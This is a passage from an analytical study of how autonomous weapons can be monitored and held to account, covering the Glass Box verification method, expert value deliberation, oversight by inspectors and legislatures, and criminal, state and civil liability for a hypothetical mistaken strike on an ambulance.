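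The weak point of the chain is inferring that the value is upheld because the norms are met. Staying away from an airport is necessary for a lawful flight but not nearly sufficient. A fuller hierarchy would contain many norms, and meeting all of them would count as lawfulness, but it could include only the norms that somebody had thought of. If nobody had written one about people who are surrendering, a weapon could attack them and still meet every requirement on the list. A clean result therefore shows only that the weapon broke none of the listed rules, although a violation is good evidence that something went wrong. Aler Tubella and colleagues claim at one point that if inputs and outputs stay inside the box, "we can guarantee that the system adheres to the value". Elsewhere they describe the result as an approximation, which is more accurate.

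The method also favours rules that are easy to measure. Aler Tubella and colleagues want a machine to be able to check each norm at any moment, quickly and with little computation, and they acknowledge that some norms are easy to build in but hard to monitor. For instance, a bank can train its software to treat similar applicants alike, but a monitor needs data on many applicants to check whether it does. With weapons, an observer can check a boundary from a single flight record, but checking a low false-match rate takes thousands of encounters, as it does in testing. The observer would also need some way to find out what each vehicle really was.

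Verdiesen and colleagues treat the drone's internal workings as a closed box for two reasons. Manufacturers often keep their software secret, and the people doing the checking may lack the skills to understand it. The boundary test also stays the same whatever software the drone is running, which is useful for weapons whose makers retrain them often. But a closed box leaves the same gap in block 9 as a battle damage assessment does, because an outside observer could not explain why the weapon had chosen its target.

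### Asking experts which values matter

Interpretation has to start from somebody's values, so Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons to an online deliberation to identify them. Fourteen took part in two sessions, including soldiers, policymakers, researchers, people from industry and a member of a non-governmental organisation. Twelve produced usable results. Of the remaining two, one had not completed the first questionnaire before the session, and one finished the questionnaire before the discussion.

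The participants considered the drone that protects soldiers clearing a road of explosives. Three days before the session, they received a questionnaire in which they listed one advantage and one disadvantage of each option and ranked the options from most to least acceptable. During the session, they chose the values at stake from a list of 16, discussed them and ranked the options again.

| Option | What the drone does | First rank | Second rank |
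|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detects weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Detects the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| E | Identifies the people by their faces with 99 per cent confidence and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| C | Detects the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Identifies the people with 99 per cent confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
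| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changed how acceptable the participants found the options. The evidence is thin, since only C and D changed places. When one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between their rank totals changes by two points, so a single participant could reverse a one-point lead. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. Most participants said they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. Verdiesen suggests that the discussion may have influenced them unconsciously, but people also rank options inconsistently when they see little difference between them.

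In both rounds, the group preferred all three options in which a person decides whether to attack. In those options, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. This preference is a more robust result because it did not depend on the discussion, but twelve volunteers cannot represent experts in general.

The participants also disagreed about what the 99 per cent meant. An expert in computer vision thought it too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the drone more reliable. If either side had written the requirements alone, it might have chosen a threshold that the other would reject. At the end, participants named values missing from the list of 16, including distinction, the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians. Specialists had prepared the list and still left out this basic principle of the laws of war, which is a good reason to involve outsiders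 before finishing such a list.

### Simulating the checks before and after a flight

Verdiesen then tested whether the checks could form a workable procedure. She based the requirements on norms that the Dutch armed forces already use, rather than on the values from the deliberation. The simulated drone was an unarmed surveillance aircraft, because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an autonomous weapon.

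She modelled the procedure in Coloured Petri Nets, a notation that represents a process as states and the events that lead from one to another. A token marks the current state, and an event can move the token only when the conditions for that event are met. The tokens are called "coloured" because they can carry data, such as whether a map is available.

Before the flight, the process checks for a map and suitable weather. It then checks whether the staff know the boundaries of the area of operations, the restricted zones and the area where the enemy could interfere electronically. If something is missing, the process enters a loop in which the staff request the map or the boundary, or replan the mission. Once everything is in place, the process calculates a route, seeks approval and requests a drone. After the flight, people compare the drone's track with the planned route and the boundaries,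 and record any deviation in a debriefing report for use in the next mission.

The simulation shows that these checks can be written as a sequence of steps that a computer can run. This helps find mistakes in a procedure, such as a way for a mission to start without approval. Searching every state the model can reach would settle whether it contains such mistakes. Verdiesen describes software for this and suggests asking drone experts to assess the model, but she had no time to validate it. The simulation provides no evidence about how often real crews would follow the procedure or whether they would notice a violation.

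It also leaves block 2 without an overseer. In theory, the governance layer monitors the drone during deployment, but in the worked case block 2 contains the coordinates of the forbidden zones, and the drone's track is compared with the plan after landing. The forum in block 3 is the mission debriefing, which the armed forces conduct themselves. Verdiesen had rejected the targeting process as independent oversight for the same reason. She also lists the drone as the actor that must give an account, but a drone cannot justify its conduct or face consequences. The operator or the commander would have to answer in its place.

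### How would anyone find and correct the averaging error?

In 2022 Verdiesen had not yet explained how review leads back to interpretation and left this to future work. Her dissertation explains it using the example of the road-clearing drone, whose software accepted identification scores of 97, 100 and 100 per cent because they averaged 99. In a larger group, one person's score can be even lower without bringing the average below 99 per cent. If everyone else in a group of *n* scores 100 per cent, that person can score as little as 100 − *n* per cent, which is 90 per cent in a group of ten and 50 per cent in a group of 50.

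Several bodies take part in the correction. The defence ministry notices the low score in its after-action review, an outside audit committee traces the score to the averaging, and a weapon review committee assesses the drone after engineers modify it. Verdiesen lists the supplier among the parties involved but does not say who must order the change.

An automatic Glass Box monitor would not have found this error. According to Verdiesen, the observation stage used the average as its criterion, so it would have reported that the drone complied. The reviewers found the error by looking at the individual scores, which an observer who saw only the drone's flight and attack would not have had.

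Choosing the right correction also requires a moral and legal judgement that monitoring cannot replace. Suppose the confidence scores are accurate and errors are independent. If three people score 97, 100 and 100, the chance that the drone has misidentified at least one of them is 3 per cent. If each scores exactly 99, the chance is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent. An individual threshold of 99 would therefore allow an attack with almost the same overall risk. Its advantage is that nobody would be attacked on much weaker evidence than the rest of the group. That is a good reason to prefer it, but people must make that judgement in the interpretation stage.

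The process has two other weaknesses. Nobody in the example is responsible for grounding other drones with the same software during the audit, so the error could recur for months. The correction also starts with a deviation in the scores rather than an inquiry into who the three people were. If the software had been 100 per cent confident that a farmer was a target, the scores would have given the reviewers no reason to look further.

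Verdiesen organises the feedback with a scheme that researchers developed from World Bank experience with citizens' comments on development projects. Its users must specify the purpose of the feedback, the people involved, the process, the tools and the environment. She assigns the feedback to political, legal, administrative and professional forums, and excludes social accountability because it lacks a formal process and the power to impose sanctions. Yet journalists revealed the Dutch role at Hawija, and press reports like theirs can give a formal forum a reason to act even though they cannot punish anyone.

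Her process has no fixed schedule either. A court acts after a violation, for example, and an auditor acts on request, so somebody must first notice a problem. She suggests that weapon review committees could examine autonomous weapons more often than conventional ones, under a standard international procedure. She also cites earlier research suggesting that the greatest barrier to feedback is the incentives of managers and organisations. A defence ministry that expects a finding to embarrass it has an incentive to resist feedback, so the outside auditor is the most valuable participant in the example.

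### Which rules could someone check during a flight?

Verdiesen and colleagues limited their checks to before and after the flight because they assumed there would be no contact with the drone in the air. Jamming, a failed link or an unprepared operator could prevent contact. They add that norms could also cover the flight if contact were possible. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022), which presents the Glass Box for uses other than weapons, also describes requirements that assessors can check automatically or even continually.

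If the link works, how long an outside observer has to intervene depends on the rule. Suppose an alarm sounds when a drone comes within 2 kilometres of a forbidden zone. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would reach the zone in 72 seconds, which is enough time for somebody to call the operator and have her turn it back. In the earlier ambulance example, the operator had only one second to spare, so an outside observer who first had to alert her would be too late.

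Live monitoring is realistic for boundaries, flight times and the number of attacks, but mostly unrealistic for individual targets. A program can check simple limits on many drones at once, whereas a person would have to look at each target. But drones whose navigation or communications the enemy has disrupted are the most likely to cross a boundary unnoticed and the hardest to monitor. An outside body would need its own source of information, such as a radar track, because a drone with a false position would report that it was inside the boundary.

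### Legal advisers and inspectors

An army could instead give a legal adviser the power to veto an attack. This would pose little risk to secrecy, since military lawyers already work with classified plans. Before launch, the adviser could reject an area that included a market, or reject a target profile that matched civilian lorries, without having to decide within seconds. But the adviser would rely on the same intelligence as the commander, which at Hawija was badly incomplete. A formal veto also does not guarantee a real check, as the role of the Dutch Red Card Holder there showed.

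Advisers in uniform are not fully independent either, because senior officers may influence their careers. One remedy would be to require advisers to report to a body outside the armed forces every refusal and every case in which a commander overruled them. Commanders would then know that the outside body would read the objection.

An inspector from an audit office or an ombudsman's staff could watch the operators' screens live. This would provide the independent confirmation that Verdiesen finds missing when crews give their account afterwards. Secrecy is a manageable problem, since the inspector could have a security clearance and publish nothing during the operation. The number of flights is a greater problem. Where full checks would take too long, Verdiesen and colleagues suggest checking at random intervals. If inspectors examine one flight in ten, they have only a 10 per cent chance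 of seeing a violation that happens once. If the same software fault causes violations on 20 flights, they have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Random inspection is therefore much more likely to find a recurring fault than a single disastrous attack.

It is harder to decide whether the inspector should also be able to stop an attack. Armed forces value unity of command, the principle that one commander has authority over an operation and responsibility for it. If an inspector stopped an attack on a rocket launcher and the launcher then killed soldiers, the commander could reasonably say that the decision had not been hers. A veto would also damage the inspector's independence, because an inspector who let an attack proceed would share responsibility for it and have a reason to defend it later.

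Giving the inspector the power to suspend further use of a type of weapon would avoid most of these difficulties. The inspector would not have to judge a target within seconds, and the commander could continue the operation by other means. This power would also help in cases like the averaging example, where nobody was required to ground the other drones.

### Notifying a legislature

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose requiring governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous weapon. They designed the requirement for offensive cyber weapons that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would confirm that it had established who authorised and commanded the deployment and that it had weighed the expected harm. It would also describe the intended targets and foreseeable collateral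 effects. It would not hand over the underlying classified evidence.

A government could meet such a duty by submitting a form with no substance. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the committee hold a closed session to question the staff who carried out the internal review, then publish a finding without the classified details. They argue that a written assurance is easy to fabricate, whereas false testimony is hard to keep consistent under repeated questioning. The argument is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it in committees that handle secrets.

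The main obstacle is legal. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that five were authorized by statute to receive classified information and could meet in closed session, but at most one could lawfully receive a notice about a specific operation while it was under way.

| Country | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed. |
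| Britain | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation. |
| France | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them. |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units. |
| India | The committee has no legal right to classified briefings. |
| United States | The intelligence committees receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules. |

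Malik and colleagues explain the pattern as a bargain in which legislators gained access to secrets by promising not to second-guess operations in progress. They classified the laws themselves and checked their work with three runs of a language model, which they rightly say does not replace a second human expert. In all three runs, the model classified only the American committees as able to receive such a notice. However, most of the bodies oversee intelligence services, and the defence committees would matter more for a drone or a missile.

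American law shows that legislative committees can be notified quickly. According to Malik and colleagues, the defence secretary must inform them in writing within 48 hours of any sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers operations to kill or capture specific individuals. Offensive cyber operations require only a quarterly briefing. The 48-hour rule would probably not cover an autonomous weapon sent to find armoured vehicles in general, because its target is not a specific person.

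Even a 72-hour deadline is too slow to prevent most wrong attacks. If a munition searches for two hours, the notice could arrive almost three days after the strike. Notification makes more sense when a government authorises a type of weapon for a campaign lasting weeks or months, because the committee can then ask questions while the campaign continues. Notification could fill block 2 for a whole mission but not for a single attack.

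A notice about Hawija would have repeated the mistaken estimate of civilian casualties. But the committee would have known about the strike within days and could have questioned the planners more than four years before journalists revealed the Dutch role. It would also have had a dated document to compare with what ministers later told parliament.

Malik and colleagues answer the objection about secrecy with a Canadian rule. It lets a minister postpone a committee's review of a current operation if the review would be harmful, but the minister must give reasons, and the postponement ends when the operation does. They would keep this rule and add the duty to notify at the time of authorisation. They also recognise that if the duty depended on an internal finding about command responsibility, a government could avoid it by never making the finding, so the duty should begin with the authorisation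 itself. A ministry could also evade the duty by describing a weapon as semi-autonomous, so the law would need its own definition of an autonomous weapon.

The Canadian rule would also suit an inspector's power to suspend a weapon. A minister could lift the suspension in an emergency, such as an attack on a city that only this weapon could stop, but would have to give the committee written reasons. The armed forces could also send the outside body an encrypted copy of each flight record and hand over the key when the operation ended. The body would then learn nothing during the operation that could endanger it, and the ministry could not later lose the only copy.

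## Who answers for an unlawful strike?

An outside body with a weapon's flight record could establish what the weapon did, but people would still have to answer for it. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous munition to destroy military lorries. Snow has covered the red cross on the roof of an ambulance inside the approved area. The munition stays within that area, classifies the ambulance as a military lorry and destroys it, killing the three people inside.

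Criminal liability would probably be limited to someone who knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but the victims' families may not find a court that will hear their claim. The military can punish lesser faults after an inquiry, if it is willing to investigate itself.

### Who could explain the strike?

Each of the people involved knows a different part of what happened, and each faces different consequences.

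| Who | What they could explain | Grounds for punishment | Possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What she saw, and whether she could have aborted | Continuing despite a serious risk she knew about, or disobeying orders | A fine or loss of pay |
| Commander | The choice of area, time and target profile | Ordering the attack despite a serious risk he knew about, or neglecting his duties | A fine or loss of pay |
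| Developer | The training data, test results and known errors | Programming the munition to attack ambulances, or perhaps concealing a defect | Damages from the company, unless it has immunity |
| Reviewing official | The evidence for approving the munition, and any conditions | Falsifying or deliberately ignoring test results | A fine or loss of pay |
| State | Why it fielded the munition, and how it dealt with earlier errors | None, since no international court tries states for crimes | Reparation for a breach of international law |

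A developer who deliberately programs a weapon to break the law can be guilty of a crime. Boutin thinks prosecuting developers for anything less would probably make them scapegoats, because they work far from the battlefield and most wrong strikes result from a combination of design choices, human errors and circumstances. But an engineer who knew that the software confused snow-covered ambulances with lorries, and hid this from the army, would deserve more blame than the operator.

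Boutin prefers civil claims against developers under national law. Suing programmers or manufacturers for negligence also has advantages, according to the legal blog Rethinking SLIC, because the claimant does not have to prove criminal intent. The army is in a better position to sue than the families are. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that "you don't really have liability in war".

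The reviewing official's responsibility depends on the conditions he attached to the approval. If he approved the munition only for use without snow, the question is who ignored that limit. If all the tests took place in summer and he set no limit, he may have been careless. The American law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", which would hold such officials responsible for foreseeable failures of the review. This would make some kinds of negligence a crime.

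### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict everything the machines will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He concluded that it would be unjust to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine itself. Because he held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, he thought it would be unethical to use these weapons.

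Applied to the ambulance, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody intended to destroy an ambulance.
2. Nobody could foresee that the munition would do so.
3. Nobody controlled the munition when it chose its target.
4. It is unfair to blame people for something they did not intend, could not foresee and did not control.

It follows that nobody is fairly to blame.

Nobody intended to destroy the ambulance, but the commander may have been reckless and so still be to blame. He was reckless if he knew of a serious risk and accepted it without good reason. We blame a driver who races past a school and hits a child for the same reason, even though he did not intend to hit anyone.

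Whether anyone could have foreseen the strike depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that the munition would hit this particular ambulance, but anyone who had read the test results would have known that it sometimes mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and that the risk rises with the number of civilian vehicles in the area. Matthias could reply that the error rate of a machine that keeps learning is unknown. But the commander knows that it is unknown, and launching such a weapon near a road is also a foreseeable risk.

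The claim about control covers only the moment of the attack. Before the launch, the commander chose the area, the duration and the target profile, and he could have waited for the snow to clear. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. These duties apply to decisions the commander did control, so he can be at fault for launching the munition without adequate precautions, even though he did not choose the ambulance.

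Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison counts against his argument, because we readily blame the adults who send children to fight.

The fourth premise is reasonable. *Meaningful human command* accepts something like it, since it holds that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. This limits what its advance control directive can achieve. A commander who signs one agrees to answer for the weapon, but signing does not make him morally responsible for failures he could not have foreseen.

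A smaller gap therefore remains. If everyone took proper care and a rare fault still caused the strike, as in the earlier example of the hidden sensor fault and the farmer's tractor, nobody would be to blame. This is a reason to compensate the families and correct the fault, but not to look for someone to punish.

Blame is also hard to assign when a strike results from many small mistakes. The developer might have used too few winter pictures, the reviewer might have overlooked this, and the commander might have skimmed the manual. Each fault could be too minor to justify serious punishment, even though together they caused three deaths. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025), a policy note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, treats the problem as one of collective moral responsibility. The idea suits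 such cases morally, but a criminal court must still decide what each defendant did and knew.

### Why criminal intent is hard to prove

Zamani (2025) notes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the growing debate about regulating autonomous weapons has renewed attention to individual criminal responsibility. The main obstacle to establishing that responsibility is the mental element of the crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.

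Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes one snow-covered ambulance in five for a lorry. The commander reads the results and launches anyway. He knows that the munition may destroy an ambulance, but not that it will, so he probably lacks the intent that the Rome Statute requires.

Other international law may set a lower threshold. Boutin reports an argument, based on Additional Protocol I and the case law of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that would allow courts to convict people who foresee and accept the risk of an attack on civilians. On this view, the commander who read the report could be guilty of a war crime, but an operator who launched the munition on his orders without knowing about the problem would not be.

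A second commander who received the same report but never opened it would be negligent at most. This gives commanders an incentive to avoid learning about a weapon's faults, because those who don't know about them are safer from prosecution. Armies can reduce this incentive by requiring commanders to confirm that they have read the test results, and by disciplining those who have not.

States could go further and make negligence a war crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports that Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, opposes this. There is a good case for her position. Accidental deaths are so common in war that prosecutors could charge many commanders, and their choice of whom to charge might look political. It would also be hard to justify punishing carelessness with an autonomous munition but not the same carelessness with artillery. National law can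 still cover some of these cases. American military law, for example, punishes some killings caused by culpable negligence.

### Can a commander be responsible for a machine's crime?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinate and known, or had reason to know, about the crime. The doctrine looks useful for autonomous weapons because it applies to commanders who never ordered the crime.

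Human Rights Watch (2015) objected that a machine cannot have the mental state needed to commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent. Punishing the munition would also be pointless. It is also unclear what should alert the commander to the danger. If a munition of the same model destroyed an ambulance in another brigade's area last month, he may have reason to suspect that his own munitions have the same fault. But if the developer has updated the software since, the earlier strike is weaker evidence.

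Dickinson reports a reply by the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy. After the Second World War, courts held leaders responsible for crimes they committed through large organisations. In Ohlin's view, their responsibility depended on their control over the organisation, not on each subordinate's intent. A weapon's freedom to choose targets would then resemble an official's discretion. Dickinson answers that effective control over a complex weapon may not exist, and notes that Ohlin still requires at least recklessness. Another weakness of the analogy is that officials, unlike an autonomous weapon, can understand that an order is criminal and refuse it.

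The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post by Gerald Mako, gives two conflicting answers. It first argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because the doctrine was designed for human hierarchies. It later calls command responsibility a key mechanism, under which a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects could be liable for war crimes.

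The second answer reaches a sensible result, but its reasoning is wrong. A commander who knowingly launches a defective munition has done something wrong himself, so a prosecutor does not need to treat the munition as his subordinate. Boutin reports a similar argument, that knowingly activating an unpredictable weapon could be reckless. Command responsibility remains useful when a human subordinate commits the crime. If the operator launched the munition knowing that it would probably destroy the ambulance, and the commander knew this but did nothing, the traditional doctrine would apply unchanged to both.

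### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. The state then owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology.

Legal writers disagree about whether autonomy makes attribution harder. Mako's post argues that it is difficult to attribute an unpredictable machine's actions to a state when no person directed them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, argues the opposite. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. An army is a state organ, so it does not matter whether a soldier or a machine carried out the action. A demanding test of control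 applies only when the state acts through outsiders, such as a militia.

Nayak and colleagues have the better argument. Soldiers launched the munition on the army's orders, which is enough to connect the strike to the state. But their proposed treaty text would weaken the rule. It would excuse a state whose weapon scored well enough on their measure of human control, if the harm resulted from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. The state would have to answer for the ambulance, because the munition stayed within its area. If the munition had flown out of the area and hit a different ambulance, the state might have escaped responsibility, although the failure would have been worse.

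Breach is the harder condition. A strike on an ambulance may be lawful if the attacker made an honest and reasonable mistake. If the army had tested the munition in snow, checked the area for civilian traffic and taken every other feasible precaution, many lawyers would say that it had broken no rule. If it had skipped these precautions, the state could be responsible even if no individual had been reckless enough to commit a crime. Boutin adds that a state may be in breach before any attack, for example if it buys a weapon without verifying that the weapon can comply with the laws of war.

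The Oxford Political Review commentary *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons undermine victims' right to a remedy, because it may be unclear who the perpetrator was or how the decision to kill was made. This is a serious practical problem, but the right does not depend on finding the perpetrator. Under principles the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, people count as victims of serious violations whether or not the person responsible has been identified or convicted. The principles are not binding, and victims must still show that a violation took place.

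Even if the families have a good case, they may have no court to bring it to. Dickinson points out that only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, that its jurisdiction is limited, and that governments are often reluctant to sue one another. National courts may grant immunity to a foreign state. According to Mako's post, claimants may also be unable to get evidence about the software and its training data, because both are classified.

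### War torts

Crootof has proposed "war torts" as a counterpart to war crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. As Dickinson describes Crootof's original argument, a state would be responsible for a serious violation of the laws of war by an autonomous weapon even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof also favours strict liability for these weapons, under which the state would have to pay even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

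Strict liability gives states a reason to consider how often they use a weapon, as well as how carefully. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, one munition in 1,000 destroys a civilian vehicle, and the state must pay $1 million in compensation each time. If the state were liable only for carelessness, it would owe nothing for these strikes. Under strict liability, they would add an average of $1,000 to the cost of each launch. But if the munition itself costs $50,000, another $1,000 is unlikely to change many decisions. The deterrent would be much stronger for a weapon with a higher error rate.

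Dickinson doubted in 2018 that the idea added much, since states were already responsible for violations of the laws of war. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) goes further and proposes that states also pay for lawful acts that harm civilians. This answers Dickinson's objection, because existing law gives the ambulance victims no claim if the strike was a lawful mistake. Under Crootof's proposal, the families would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The rule would apply to every weapon, autonomous or not.

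This wider scheme would require new law, and Boutin says strict liability for states would need a new treaty. Crootof argued earlier that holding states responsible for autonomous weapons only required clarifying existing rules, which is largely true of attribution. Governments might resist paying for lawful attacks, although some already make voluntary payments to civilians they have harmed. They might accept a legal duty more readily if paying did not imply that they had committed a crime. The treaty would also have to create a body to hear claims, or the families would still find the courts closed to them.

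### Administrative accountability

Dickinson argues that scholars have overlooked the procedures armies and ministries already use to investigate their own conduct. She starts from six questions by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw: who is accountable, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard and with what consequences. Most of these questions have narrow answers in a criminal trial. An administrative inquiry can examine an entire organisation, apply a lower standard than criminal intent and recommend reforms as well as penalties.

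Her main example is the American air strike of 3 October 2015 on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The strike killed 42 people. The crew meant to attack a nearby building that insurgents controlled. According to the military investigation, the aircraft took off early, before the crew received the list of protected sites. Its video link failed, and enemy fire disrupted the alignment of its targeting system. Troops on the ground confirmed the target without being able to see it. Senior officials had both the list and the hospital's coordinates but did not notice that they matched.

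The investigation found violations of the laws of war but no war crimes, a conclusion some human rights organisations disputed. No one faced criminal proceedings, but sixteen service members, including a general, received disciplinary measures ranging from removal from command to retraining. The defence secretary also ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training and command systems.

That case involved no autonomous weapon, but a similar inquiry into the ambulance strike could address several faults that a criminal court would probably have to leave aside. It could reprimand the commander for not reading the test report, remove the reviewing official and ground the munition until engineers had retrained the software. American military policy requires an investigation of every credible allegation that someone violated the laws of war, not only suspected war crimes. Dickinson also cites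 the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to suppress all violations, including those that are not crimes.

Military inquiries are weak on Mashaw's question of who must answer to whom, because soldiers usually answer to other soldiers. The commander who appoints the investigator may have approved the weapon or the operation. The inquiry may also depend on reports from the people under investigation, and at Hawija the commander's own report was incomplete. Some countries allow more independent inquiries. Australia, for example, can hold a formal inquiry that is generally public and can compel civilians to testify. For the ambulance strike, such an inquiry could question the company's engineers as well as the crew. It would come closer to accountability in Bovens's sense if an outside body could also reject its findings and impose consequences.

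### Blame on the nearest operator

Inquiries can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly protects the system's reputation.

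One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled, but its stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme. When the pilot took the right action, the warning sounded again, as if he had made a mistake. The design of the warning made pilot error more likely, which is easy to overlook when the crash is described simply as pilot error.

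The ambulance operator is in a similar position. The munition's record shows that she watched the final approach and did not press the abort button. But she had 12 seconds, the snow hid the red cross, and her screen read "military lorry" with 96 per cent confidence. Automation bias would make her likely to accept that label. Her superiors might find it convenient to blame her, since this would protect the people who bought and approved the munition.

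An inquiry can reduce this risk by establishing what information, time and authority each person had, and only then considering fault. It should begin with decisions made well before the launch, when people had weeks to think. Discipline after the Kunduz strike reached as high as a general, which could hardly have happened if the inquiry had examined only the last few seconds.

Elish's concern is compatible with holding some operators responsible. If the red cross had been clearly visible for a minute and the abort link had worked, the operator would have to explain why she did not abort the strike. She would also be at fault if she had switched off a warning or launched the munition outside its approved area.

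### Why records and payments are not enough

Even if the munition kept a complete record, and investigators can explain exactly how it mistook the ambulance for a lorry, they still have to decide whether launching in snow was reasonable. From the same record, one panel might conclude that a careful commander would have waited a day, while another might conclude that the risk was justified because the lorries were carrying ammunition to a battle.

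The munition's record also cannot show what the commander knew. For that, investigators need test reports, planning documents and testimony about what he read. Mako's post proposes mandatory logging so that courts can judge whether harm was foreseeable and who caused it. Logging would help show who caused the harm, but whether it was foreseeable depends largely on information people had before the munition began recording.

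Compensation has a different limitation, because a state can pay without explaining anything. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner eight years earlier. It did not admit fault, and the settlement ended Iran's case before the International Court of Justice could rule. The US Navy had published an investigation in 1988, but the payment did not depend on its findings.

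Strict liability could make this more common. If the ambulance victims' families no longer had to prove fault, they would receive money sooner, but a court would have less reason to ask why the munition failed. The same software might then destroy another ambulance. A war torts treaty could therefore require the state to pay promptly and then disclose the cause by a fixed date, with an independent body examining whatever the state kept secret.

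## Can one layer make up for another?

Controls that act before harm occurs can sometimes replace one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the abort link, for example, a commander can limit the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter flight. Compensation and inquiries come after people have died, so they can make up for poor control before an attack only by making the next commander more careful.

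Such limits can replace the ability to intervene, but only when little is likely to change between launch and impact. Adding layers also protects less than one might expect, because one bad image or missing data link can defeat several at once.

### When are limits before launch enough?

As Conroy points out, most modern weapons leave a gap in time and distance between a person's decision and its effect. If nobody can reach the weapon during that gap, only earlier decisions control it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a test for whether an earlier order is enough for control. He proposes that a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, add that she must be confident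 that the real battlefield resembles the one she had in mind.

That confidence fades with time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each hour of an important change in the area, such as civilians arriving. The chance that nothing important has changed after *t* hours is 0.9ᵗ. It is 98 per cent after ten minutes, 81 per cent after two hours and 39 per cent after nine hours, which is how long Israel's Harpy NG munition can search an area for enemy radar.

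A human check shortly before the attack resets the time over which information about the target can become outdated. If an operator examines the target five minutes before impact and would notice any change, the information is 99 per cent likely to still be correct at impact, however long the munition has been flying.

The table applies this to three weapons. Blocks 4 and 5 are the commander's limits and the operator's supervision. Blocks 7, 8 and 9 are the weapon's input, feedback and record, and block 2 is outside monitoring. All three also need the testing and approval in block 1.

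| Weapon | Blocks that carry the control | Blocks that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | 4, 7 and 8 | 5, for individual shots |
| Loitering munition over a town | 5, with 4 and 7 reliable only at first | 8, which cannot detect most changes in the town |
| Swarm with no data link | 4, 7 and 8 | 2 and 5, and usually 9 |

The gun fires at incoming missiles within seconds, so little can change around its target, and no sailor has time to assess each missile. The crew instead controls when the gun may fire automatically and in which directions, and can switch it off when a friendly helicopter is due to land. On the open sea, these limits achieve most of what human intervention could, but they would not near a busy airport.

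While a munition flies over a town, an enemy crew can drive a mobile radar from an empty field to the street beside a school. The radar still matches the munition's target profile and may be inside the approved area, so every technical check can succeed. Only a person who can see the school, or knows it is there, can prevent the attack. If the link to that person fails, the munition should abort. An army that cannot accept aborted attacks would have to limit the flight to a few minutes or use another weapon.

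A swarm with no link to its crew depends entirely on its limits, and limits on each drone do not necessarily limit the swarm. If 20 drones may each attack once, the commander has authorised 20 attacks. To stop after five, the drones would have to count one another's attacks over radio links that an enemy can jam. If one drone misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, those links could also spread the error to the others. If the drones explode without sending back any data, an inquiry will have little evidence. Limits can adequately replace the crew's control only where there are almost no civilians or friendly forces, such as a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships.

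### Should one level of control apply to every weapon?

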